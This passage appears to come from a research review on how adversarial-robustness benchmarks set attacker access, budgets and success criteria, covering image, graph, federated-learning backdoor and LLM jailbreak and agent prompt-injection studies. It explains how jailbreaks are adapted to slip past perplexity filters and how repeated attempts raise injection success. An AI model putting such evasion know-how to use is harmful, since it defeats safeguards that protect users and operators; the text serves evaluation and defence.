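Suya and colleagues separately consider how much the attacker's data overlaps with the victim's training data, and whether the attacker has enough to train a useful surrogate model. Many of the attacks they surveyed never query the victim and rely entirely on surrogates trained on the same data as the victim. Someone attacking a company's private model is more likely to have plenty of loosely similar pictures from the internet, and the survey found no attack designed for that situation. This matters because transfer attacks can lose much of their success when the two datasets don't overlap. Two benchmarks could both describe their attacks as black-box even though only one gives the attacker the victim's training data.

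Unequal access can also make a new attack look better than it is. One example is ODS-RGF, which its inventors compared with Square Attack, the random search used in AutoAttack. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and Square Attack 2,317, but ODS-RGF could use four surrogate models and Square Attack had none. Most of ODS-RGF's advantage came from the surrogates. Suya and colleagues later gave Square Attack the same surrogates, first using them to alter the images and then running Square Attack only on the images for which this failed. This combination needed 117 queries on average and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

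More access doesn't always produce a higher success rate in published results. Many commercial services return only the top scores, yet the survey found just one attack designed for that level of access. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to it and outperformed the existing attack, but an attack that sees only the final label did better than both over most of the range up to 100,000 queries. A real attacker could ignore the scores, so this result reflects how little work has gone into attacks that use them. At each level of access, a benchmark should therefore also run the attacks from every lower level and count the best result for each test case.

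### Attacks on commercial services without queries

Attackers can sometimes succeed with no access. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent four commercial vision services altered pictures that they had prepared on their own models, called surrogates. They did not use the services' replies to improve the attack. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings and ran each on the same 200 pictures.

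| Average success on everyday objects (%) | Google Cloud Vision | Baidu | AWS Rekognition | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service missed the correct label | 23.2 | 19.3 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Service returned the surrogate's wrong label | 10.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 9.7 |

Aliyun's second figure can be higher than its first because the services return several labels per picture, so a wrong label may appear next to the right one. Having several labels also makes success hard to define. Mao and colleagues had to decide by hand which of a service's labels matched each class, and they ignored labels below a confidence of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two. They discourage readers from ranking the services by these figures. The first row also counts any picture that a service would have got wrong without an attack.

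The averages describe an inexperienced attacker who picks a setting at random. Such an attacker would fail most of the time, but each attempt takes few resources. Earlier laboratory tests had found that simpler surrogates produce better transfer attacks, but that advice would not have helped, because against these services a surrogate of medium depth could beat both simpler and deeper ones. The results are from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how the same services would perform today.

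### Adding nodes to a graph

An attacker may also be unable to change most of the input. The attacks on graph classifiers described earlier add or remove links between existing nodes. In a social network, that could mean taking over other people's accounts, whereas anyone can open a new account. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) therefore includes a scenario in which attackers can only add new nodes, as well as the usual one in which they alter links.

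In the new scenario, the attacker doesn't know the model or its defence and has a limited number of queries. The model has already finished training on trusted data. The attacker may add a fixed number of nodes, each with a limited number of links and with features in a normal range. Zheng and colleagues also restricted the defenders by hiding the test nodes until the attack. An earlier contest, KDD Cup 2020, had let defenders see the test nodes during training, so they could spot the added nodes by remembering the genuine ones.

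On its largest graph, which has about 660,000 nodes, the strongest attack lowered the average accuracy of ten leading models from 66.7% to 60.8%. A graph attention network without adversarial training fell from 68.0% to 56.6%, while one with adversarial training fell only from 67.9% to 67.7%. Even limited attackers can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, and some defences work well against them.

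These attackers could, however, see the whole graph and every label except those of the test nodes, which is far more than an outsider would usually know about a private network. But they prepared their strongest attacks on surrogate models and did not fit them to each defence. Zheng and colleagues accept Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. They try to respect it by running every attack against many defences, but this does not replace attacks fitted to each defence, like those of Mujkanovic and colleagues.

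### Federated learning: one training round

Federated learning lets many devices train one model together while their data stays where it is. Google has used it for word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and Apple for speech recognition in Siri. One round works as follows:

1. The server picks some of the devices at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these devices trains the model briefly on its own data.
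3. Each device sends back an update, which is the difference between the new parameters and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

In symbols,

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\Delta_i$$

where G_t is the model after round t, n the number of devices picked, Δ_i the update from device i, and w_i its weight, usually in proportion to how much data it has. The weights add up to 1.

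The server has no access to the data, so it can't check how a device computed its update. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data on a device and lets the normal software compute a harmful update. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the device and sends any update they like. If the server averages ten equally weighted updates, a malicious device can multiply its own by ten to cancel the division. The attacker may want to make the model less accurate overall (an untargeted attack) or plant a backdoor.

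### The 2021 study: far fewer compromised devices

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared published tests of untargeted attacks with the conditions they considered realistic for phones and similar devices.

| | Published tests | Realistic range |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Devices picked each round | All | A small fraction |
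| Compromised devices | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% for data poisoning, 0.01% for model poisoning |

Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its devices would control 250 million phones. The published tests look more like a group of banks or hospitals, in which every member takes part in each round. But model poisoning in such a group would require breaking into many professionally run organisations and staying there unnoticed.

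The realistic limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, so they are informed guesses about what attackers can do. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of real systems but also a stake in the result.

With these smaller shares, models trained fairly well even when the server used plain averaging. The paper's introduction gives these figures:

| Accuracy with plain averaging (%) | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
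|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust", which seems too strong for losses of 9 or 10 points. Elsewhere they call a fall from 85% to 78–82% significant for a real product. The figures are also inconsistent. For FEMNIST, the results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, instead of 2 and 10.

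Random selection provides most of the protection. The FEMNIST test simulated 34,000 devices and picked 50 in each of 500 rounds. At that rate, the server would pick three compromised devices, about 0.01% of the total, only about twice between them. With plain averaging, being picked once is enough to ruin the model, because the attacker can send an enormous update. But the study scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so ruining a nearly finished model would barely affect the score. This scoring is reasonable if the server keeps its best model and can go back to it, but otherwise it understates the damage.

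The evidence is stronger for servers that use norm-bounding, a simple defence. The server shrinks any update that exceeds a maximum size, so a malicious device cannot outweigh the others by sending a huge update. At the realistic shares of malicious devices, every attack reduced accuracy by less than 1 point on all three data sets. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed new attacks for this test and assumed that the attacker knew the server's size limit. They limited the attacker to a realistic share of devices but let it adapt to the defence, which makes the low losses more convincing.

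Many servers may lack even this protection. Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) lists nine industry platforms for federated learning and finds no defence against poisoning in seven of them.

### How many devices an attacker needs

Several published attacks assume that a fixed number of malicious devices takes part in every round. Chen and colleagues object that an attacker can't arrange this when the server picks devices at random. In their example, the server picks 10 of 100 devices each round, and the attacker wants at least 4 malicious ones among them with 99% probability. If a share p of all devices is malicious and each pick is independent, the number of malicious devices X follows the binomial distribution:

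$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

With 70 compromised devices, p is 0.70 and the probability is 98.9%. With 71 it is 99.1%, so the attacker needs 71, as Chen and colleagues state. The server actually picks ten different devices, though, while the binomial formula allows it to pick the same one twice. For K compromised devices, the exact formula is

$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{100-K}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

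This gives 98.9% for 68 devices and 99.1% for 69. Picking without replacement therefore lowers the requirement slightly, to 69.

Either figure is unrealistically high for a real attacker, but both depend on requiring near certainty in each round. An attacker with only 10 of the 100 devices would have at least 4 of them picked in 0.8% of rounds, or about four times in 500 rounds, which might be enough for someone willing to wait.

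Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a 0.001% chance (0.1⁵). This is the chance that the server picks one particular device five times in a row. At least one of the attacker's ten devices takes part in 67% of rounds, so if any of them will do, the chance of five in a row is about 13%. The calculations show that guaranteed participation is unrealistic, but finding out whether attacks fail without it takes an experiment.

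### The 2026 study: weaker and less stable backdoors

Chen and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on six data sets of images, text and tables. They simulated 100 devices, of which 1 to 10 were malicious. The server picked 10 devices per round and combined their updates by plain averaging. Under the paper's practical rules, attackers may not enlarge their own updates or see those of honest devices. To see the honest updates, an attacker would have to wait for them and might miss the deadline for sending its own.

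The attacks ran under "ideal" and "practical" conditions. In the ideal conditions, devices had similar data and equally good hardware and connections. In the practical conditions, these varied, so some devices trained for less time or dropped out. Each attack was measured by its average success rate over the last tenth of the training rounds and by how much that rate fluctuated.

Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the data sets. The practical results were much less uniform:

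- **Lost strength.** On Texas100, a set of hospital records, three attacks (DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin) had much lower success rates however many devices were malicious. A fourth, EdgeCase, remained effective. Replace also largely failed on shopping records.
- **Became unstable.** Success fluctuated widely between rounds on both sets of tables and both sets of images. More malicious devices did not always help the attacker.
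- **Harmed normal accuracy.** DBA reached a high success rate on shopping records with one particular number of malicious devices, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. The operator of a real system would probably notice.

Several attacks still did well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, so the practical conditions did not remove the danger. A company that trains a text model this way could be falsely reassured by the results on tabular data.

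The study doesn't show how much of the change came from reduced access. Chen and colleagues name random selection among the causes, but their description of the attacks applies it in both conditions, and the differences they list between the conditions concern data, hardware and connections. To test the effect of random selection, they would need to change only the selection rule. The failure of Replace is unsurprising, since that attack works by enlarging its updates, which Chen and colleagues ban. They defend the ban on the grounds that enlarged updates damage normal accuracy and that more than half of the industry platforms let the server inspect individual updates.

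The first federated study covers untargeted attacks and the second reports results only for backdoors, so neither confirms the other. They also differ on what counts as realistic. Chen and colleagues' smallest attacker has 1% of the devices, ten times the 2021 limit for data poisoning and a hundred times the limit for model poisoning. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is also a benchmark for federated backdoors built around practical constraints. Anyone who builds such a benchmark needs to state the actual limits, since "practical" evidently has no agreed meaning.

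### Likely attackers and possible ones

A test that limits the attacker's access can miss weaknesses that a later attacker will reach. Someone who can only query a model may be able to train a close copy of it and then use white-box attacks on the copy. This still takes many queries, and Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least 4 million for models trained on CIFAR-10. But attacks also improve without any increase in access, as the drop from 1,242 queries to 117 illustrates. In federated learning, an attacker might control many more devices than the 2021 limits allow. *XFED* (2026) argues that infecting real devices with malware is a more realistic way to control a significant share of devices than registering fake ones, and presents an attack in which the infected devices don't need to communicate.

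One argument for limiting the attacker's access is that anyone deciding how much to spend on a defence needs to know what likely attackers can do. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because their owners guard the parameters, and describes transfer attacks as the most realistic kind. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar argument based on cost. They estimate that each physical device costs about $25, so even 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, before paying engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Attackers could rent infected phones instead, but people with that much control could steal passwords or demand ransoms. An insider who could reach a tenth of all devices could probably take over the server too.

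This argument works best for attackers who want money quickly. It is weaker for a company that wants to spoil a rival's product, a motive Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves give for untargeted attacks. As with the graph defences, a claim that a defence is sound in general still needs to be tested against a fully informed attacker.

Limited access also makes defences harder to compare, because a useless defence may score almost as well as a good one when the attacker can do little. Weak attacks make this worse, and they are common. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that 40% used simplistic attacks and around 30% tested only on the easy MNIST digits. Unless the researchers also attacked an undefended system, a low attack success rate in such a paper could be due to the defence, the restricted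 attacker, the weak attack or the easy data.

Benchmark designers can test several levels of access instead of relying on a single guess about the attacker. Both federated studies varied the share of compromised devices, so a reader who thinks the 2021 limits are too low can look up the results for a higher share. In most of the 2021 tests, norm-bounding kept the loss from untargeted attacks below 1 point even with 1% of devices compromised, which is a hundred times the limit for model poisoning. With 10% compromised, some attacks did serious damage.

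## What the attacker may change and how much it may spend

Two attackers with the same access to a model can differ in how much they may change an input and how much work they may put into the attack. Image researchers agreed on a standard limit for changes years ago, but language-model researchers mostly have not. They also have to decide how many attempts to allow, because a model that resists one attempt may fail after a hundred.

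### The usual budget for images

Under a perturbation budget ε, the changes δ that an attacker may add to a picture are

$$\Delta_p = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

where p = ∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value and p = 2 for straight-line distance. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, RobustBench sets ε to 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet.

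The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, gives an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by half its full range, about 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget permits.

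Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the correct label should stay the same for every allowed change. That principle rules out very large budgets, but the specific choice of 8/255 is a matter of custom. RobustBench uses the budgets that developers trained their models with, so a benchmark that moved to 12/255 would test most published models outside the range they were trained for.

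Keeping the budget fixed has made progress easy to see. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 66.56% in March 2021 to 73.71% in April 2026. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) credit the accepted budget with significant progress in computer vision, but say it held back work on other kinds of threat model.

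### Is 8/255 too strong?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at this budget is unrealistically strong because its changes are easy to detect. They attacked a network with ordinary training and added a simple detector, which uses a Fourier transform to separate coarse patterns from fine ones and a standard classifier trained to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. An attack counted only if it fooled the network and the detector missed it.

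AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on every CIFAR-10 image, but its success rate fell to 0.33% when a detector used the network's internal features. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two older attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network, still succeeded 47% and 41% of the time against that detector. AutoAttack was also easier to detect in larger images. On ImageNet, a detector given only the image missed 11% of these attacks at 32 × 32 pixels and 4% at 64 × 64.

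For comparison with the 47% and 41%, a detector that guessed at random would miss half of all attacks. This detector's accuracy against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner was about what guessing would produce. It would presumably have flagged about half of the clean pictures too, so nobody could have used it against those attacks.

The experiment shows that AutoAttack leaves obvious traces, but not that every harmful change within 8/255 does. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and AutoAttack may use far more of the budget than it needs against an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues completely evaded a different detector with an attack designed for it. The objection is therefore stronger against using AutoAttack to represent a real attacker than against using RobustBench to test whether harmful changes exist. Reducing ε alone would not resolve the objection, because Lorenz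 and colleagues tried a range of smaller budgets and still considered AutoAttack's changes too large.

The budget can also be too large for the models in the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers, most without adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without it to below 10% accuracy. Scores that low can't distinguish the models, so the study used weaker attacks. Lowering the budget ε would have been better, since a weak attack at the usual ε only gives a looser upper bound on the same robust accuracy.

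### Inputs that have to stay valid

For many kinds of data, a benchmark has to check that altered inputs still obey the rules of that data, instead of limiting the size of the change. An altered malware file still has to run, and an altered loan application is useless to a fraudster if the monthly payment no longer matches the amount and the term.

In the 2026 study of tabular data described earlier, attacks that searched for valid records did more damage than attacks that ignored the validity rules and mostly produced invalid records. A validity rule therefore gives a fair result only if the attack accounts for the rule while it searches.

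### A limit for text

Jailbreaks range from gibberish to polite persuasion, so it is hard to say how large a change an attacker has made. Boreiko and colleagues instead propose limiting the attacker to text that a simple filter would accept.

The filter is based on how often each pair of neighbouring tokens, or bigram, occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The estimated probability of token w_n after the token before it is

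$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where C is the number of occurrences. Adding 1 to the count of every pair keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The perplexity of eight tokens in a row, which contain seven pairs, is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

If each of the seven pairs has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. If one pair has a probability of 1 in a billion instead, the perplexity rises to about 7,200, and if two pairs do, it rises to about 52,000.

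The filter rejects a prompt if any eight consecutive tokens have a perplexity above 38,276, so it would accept the text with one freak pair and reject the text with two. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold because 99.9% of normal text passes it, and the same share of a separate collection of ordinary prompts passed too. But the normal text is mostly English. When they translated 300 test requests, the filter rejected 29% of the German versions and 69% of the Finnish ones, compared with 0.3% of the English originals.

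They then ran five attacks on ten open-weight models, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench and a system prompt that tells the model to be safe.

- **PRS** puts the request in a handwritten template and changes the tokens of a suffix at random, keeping changes that help.
- **GCG** is the gradient attack mentioned earlier, which also tunes a suffix.
- **AutoDAN** breeds new prompts from old ones, with a language model supplying variations.
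- **PAIR** has a language model rewrite the request.
- **BEAST** builds a suffix from tokens that the target model itself considers likely.

| Average success (%) | Original attack, no filter | Original attack, filter | Adapted attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

(The paper prints an average of 9% for GCG with the filter, but its figures for the ten models average 1%.)

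The middle column would badly mislead a benchmark's readers, because simply adding the filter puts the strongest attack last. PRS and GCG choose tokens only for their effect on the model, so their suffixes mix alphabets, code fragments and broken words. The original PRS suffixes for Llama 2 7B had a typical perplexity of 12 million, about 300 times the filter's limit. The other three attacks produce more fluent text, so the filter affects them much less.

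Adapting the attacks was fairly easy. GCG now considers only replacement tokens that pass the filter. PRS accepts a change only if it helps the attack and passes the filter, and it draws its tokens from the 100,000 most common pairs. The typical perplexity of its text against Llama 2 7B fell to 36,045, just under the limit. The text still isn't readable, with sequences such as "people mention place daily life The to you", but each pair of words is common enough for it to pass.

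The filter gives some protection, though this is partly obscured in the averages. The success rate of adapted PRS fell from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 46% to 45% on Gemma 7B. With a stricter threshold that passes 95% of normal text, PRS reached only about 25% on Llama 2 7B, but many operators would not accept that many false alarms.

Unlike ε, this limit matches a defence that an operator could install. Boreiko and colleagues note that the chip maker NVIDIA recommends perplexity checks for deployed products. A benchmark designer can therefore justify the limit by pointing to an actual defence, whereas ε relies on an assumption about which image changes preserve the label.

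### Counting computation

Boreiko and colleagues also measure the attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They estimate the cost of running a model as

$$\mathrm{FLOPs} \approx 2 \times d \times k$$

where d is the number of parameters and k the number of tokens the model reads and writes. Computing gradients adds twice that amount. The total includes every model the attacker uses, such as one that rewrites prompts or judges the replies.

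Counting only the target's responses can understate how much computation an attack uses. In the jailbreak comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG sends the target one finished prompt per request, while PAIR can collect up to nine responses. But GCG first runs 250 rounds of optimisation with 512 candidate suffixes in each, or 128,000 candidates in total.

FLOP counts also omit work done before the attack. An attacker who copies a jailbreak from a website uses no FLOPs, and the totals for PRS and AutoDAN leave out the work of the people who wrote their starting prompts. Boreiko and colleagues reply that developers will probably patch such templates in newer models, which limits the templates' value.

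Computation can affect the verdict on a defence, as a comparison of two perplexity filters shows. One filter measures perplexity with counts of word pairs, and the other, like some earlier defences, measures it with the language model itself. Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS to both kinds of filter and ran it on 50 requests against Llama 2 7B.

| | PRS success | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
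| Bigram filter | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Filter using the model's own perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The second filter is no harder to defeat, but defeating it takes 4.5 times as much computation. A benchmark with a tight limit on computation could stop the attack early and rank that filter higher. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness. Their view is supported by how little computation either attack needs. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about nine minutes to defeat the first filter and 39 to defeat the second.

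### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the formula mentioned earlier for the chance of at least one success:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Applying it to a benchmark's average success rate also requires assuming that p is the same for every task.

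*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a test of this effect. CAISI staff attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated environments. The five injected tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, whereas the formula would give practically 100% for 25 attempts.

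Later tests of other models show the same gap. The table adds figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports results from the security firm Gray Swan. The other rows come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 5 (July 2026). The formula's predictions use each row's single-attempt or per-attempt rate.

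| Model and test | Success per attempt (%) | Attempts | Formula (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five AgentDojo tasks | 57 | 25 | 100 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3 | 200 | 45 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20 |
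| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03 | 200 | 100 | 57.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56 | 200 | 67 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54 | 200 | 66 | 7 |

The gap is probably mainly due to tasks differing in difficulty, since extra attempts add little on easy tasks, which usually succeed the first time, or on the hardest ones. In an invented example, five tasks have single-attempt success rates of 99%, 95%, 80%, 10% and 1%, which average 57%, as in CAISI's test. After 25 attempts, the first three are almost certain to succeed, the fourth has a 93% chance and the fifth 22%, so the average is only 83%.

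The last row of the table is an extreme case. Opus 5 faced 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 2,800 in total. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The overall rate doesn't show that the model withstood every attempt in the other 13.

It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. Several of these attackers learn from earlier interactions with a model, so later attempts may be better than early ones, or the attacker may keep repeating an approach that can't work.

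Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a different probability for each request. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

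$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that remain unbroken shrinks as a power of N, much more slowly than under the simple formula. With α = 0.4, for instance, ten times as many attempts leave 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. A small α means that the attack almost never works on many of the requests.

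Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law and models the differences between requests with another distribution. Predictions far beyond the number of attempts made are therefore uncertain, and a benchmark should label them as predictions.

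An attacker can succeed by sampling many responses to the same harmful request, without disguising it. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording. None succeeded with one response per request, but with 100 responses each, a language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes.

Some of that rise may be due to the judge's mistakes, which follow the same formula, so a judge that is accurate enough for one attempt per request may not be accurate enough for a hundred. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one false success in 100 harmless replies for 63% of requests.

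### Should a benchmark limit the attacker's effort?

Nasr and colleagues, who re-tested the twelve language-model defences, think evaluators should not cap the attacker's computation. This makes sense if the aim is to learn whether a defence can be broken at all. Hardware gets cheaper and attacks get more efficient, so a defence that survives only because breaking it is too expensive today may not last. An attacker may also be able to develop an attack once and reuse it. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new injections for one AgentDojo environment, which raised the success rate on held-out tasks there from 11% to 81%. The same injections worked in the other three environments.

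If attackers can spend unlimited effort, however, a benchmark may no longer distinguish between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, which matters to a company choosing between them.

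Cost also matters to real attackers. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact set-up and each further attempt increases the risk of detection. The effect of detection can be large. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and independently gets the attacker blocked with probability q, and that a success still counts if the block comes on the same attempt. The chance of ever succeeding is then

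$$\frac{p}{p + q - pq}$$

If p is 0.5% and q is 1%, this is about 33%, however patient the attacker is. Without detection, the same attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts and would almost certainly succeed eventually.

Queries to a live service and computation on the attacker's own machines need different limits. An operator can count and block queries, so a benchmark can reasonably cap them at a number the operator would enforce. Nobody can stop an attacker from running a downloaded model for another week, and a cap on that computation mostly favours defences that take a lot of computation to break but are not robust. A benchmark can instead plot attack success against FLOPs, as Boreiko and colleagues do, and continue the attack until more computation no longer helps.

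## What counts as a successful attack

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, which software can check. A language model's reply to a harmful request may be a refusal, a paragraph with no useful content, a flawed attempt or a working set of instructions, so a judge has to decide which of these count as successes.

Suppose 100 attempts at an attack produce 60 refusals, 15 empty replies, 15 flawed attempts and 10 useful answers. The attack's success rate is 40% if anything other than a refusal counts, 25% if the model has to make a real attempt, and 10% if the answer has to be useful. Moving from the loosest criterion to the strictest raises the model's robustness score from 60% to 90%, although neither the model nor the attack has changed. A stricter judge makes attacks look weaker and defences stronger. A new defence can therefore appear to beat an older one only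 because its developers chose a stricter judge.

### Attempted harm or useful harm

Many early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases. Two benchmarks from early 2024 replaced this test with stricter ones.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful if the model carried out the requested behaviour or clearly tried to. A program for secretly recording keystrokes counts even if the code has errors, because the aim is to measure the model's safety training separately from its ability. Vague or very short replies don't count, and neither does harmful text unrelated to the request. The judge is a version of Llama 2 13B trained for this task.

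Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ask how much the reply would help the attacker. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

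where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with ratings of 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.25)/2, or 0.5.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT both checked their judges against people. On about 600 labelled replies, HarmBench's judge agreed with people 93% of the time, while the search for refusal phrases agreed 70% of the time. The phrase search also counted 72% of random harmless paragraphs as successful attacks. For StrongREJECT, five hired labellers rated 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreaks. The table compares several judges with the labellers' median ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

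| Judge | Average bias (positive means too generous) | Average size of error | Rank correlation with people's order of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge (an earlier prompt) | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The phrase search's scores were too high by almost half the scale, and they tended to rank the jailbreaks incorrectly. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also tended to make the answers worse. They tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also applied the jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions, and GPT-4o's results fell.

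This explains some high early success rates. Another group reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly empty or incoherent replies. Of the 37 jailbreaks they ran on GPT-4o, only two scored above 0.5.

HarmBench's judge came almost as close to the human ratings as StrongREJECT's, although it doesn't require a useful answer. Most of the fall in success rates therefore seems to come from no longer counting empty replies. The difference between a flawed attempt and a useful answer probably matters more for difficult requests, and Souly and colleagues chose requests that moderately capable models could answer. HarmBench's criterion suits a developer who wants to know whether safety training held, since a model that attempts a harmful task and fails today may succeed after an upgrade.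 StrongREJECT's criterion is closer to the harm an attacker could do now, though a reply can be specific and convincing but wrong.

### How accurate judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges, and both of these still did well. StrongREJECT's rubric, run with a newer language model, agreed with people on 89.5% of the 400 replies in one data set and 93.0% of the 330 in another. HarmBench's judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the first set. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets, with 92.3% and 95.2%. JADES's developers created the first data set, but JADES also led on the second.

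When most attacks fail, a judge can agree with people on most replies and still count many false successes. In the second set, people counted 73 of the 330 replies as successes, so a judge that labeled every reply a failure would be right 78% of the time. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, was right 85.5% of the time. Its other published figures imply that it correctly identified about 55 successes, missed 18 and counted 30 failures as successes. It would report a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

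*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic about judges. Using 6,642 human labels for replies from four models, it finds that judges were on average only slightly better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. For plain harmful requests, HarmBench's judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

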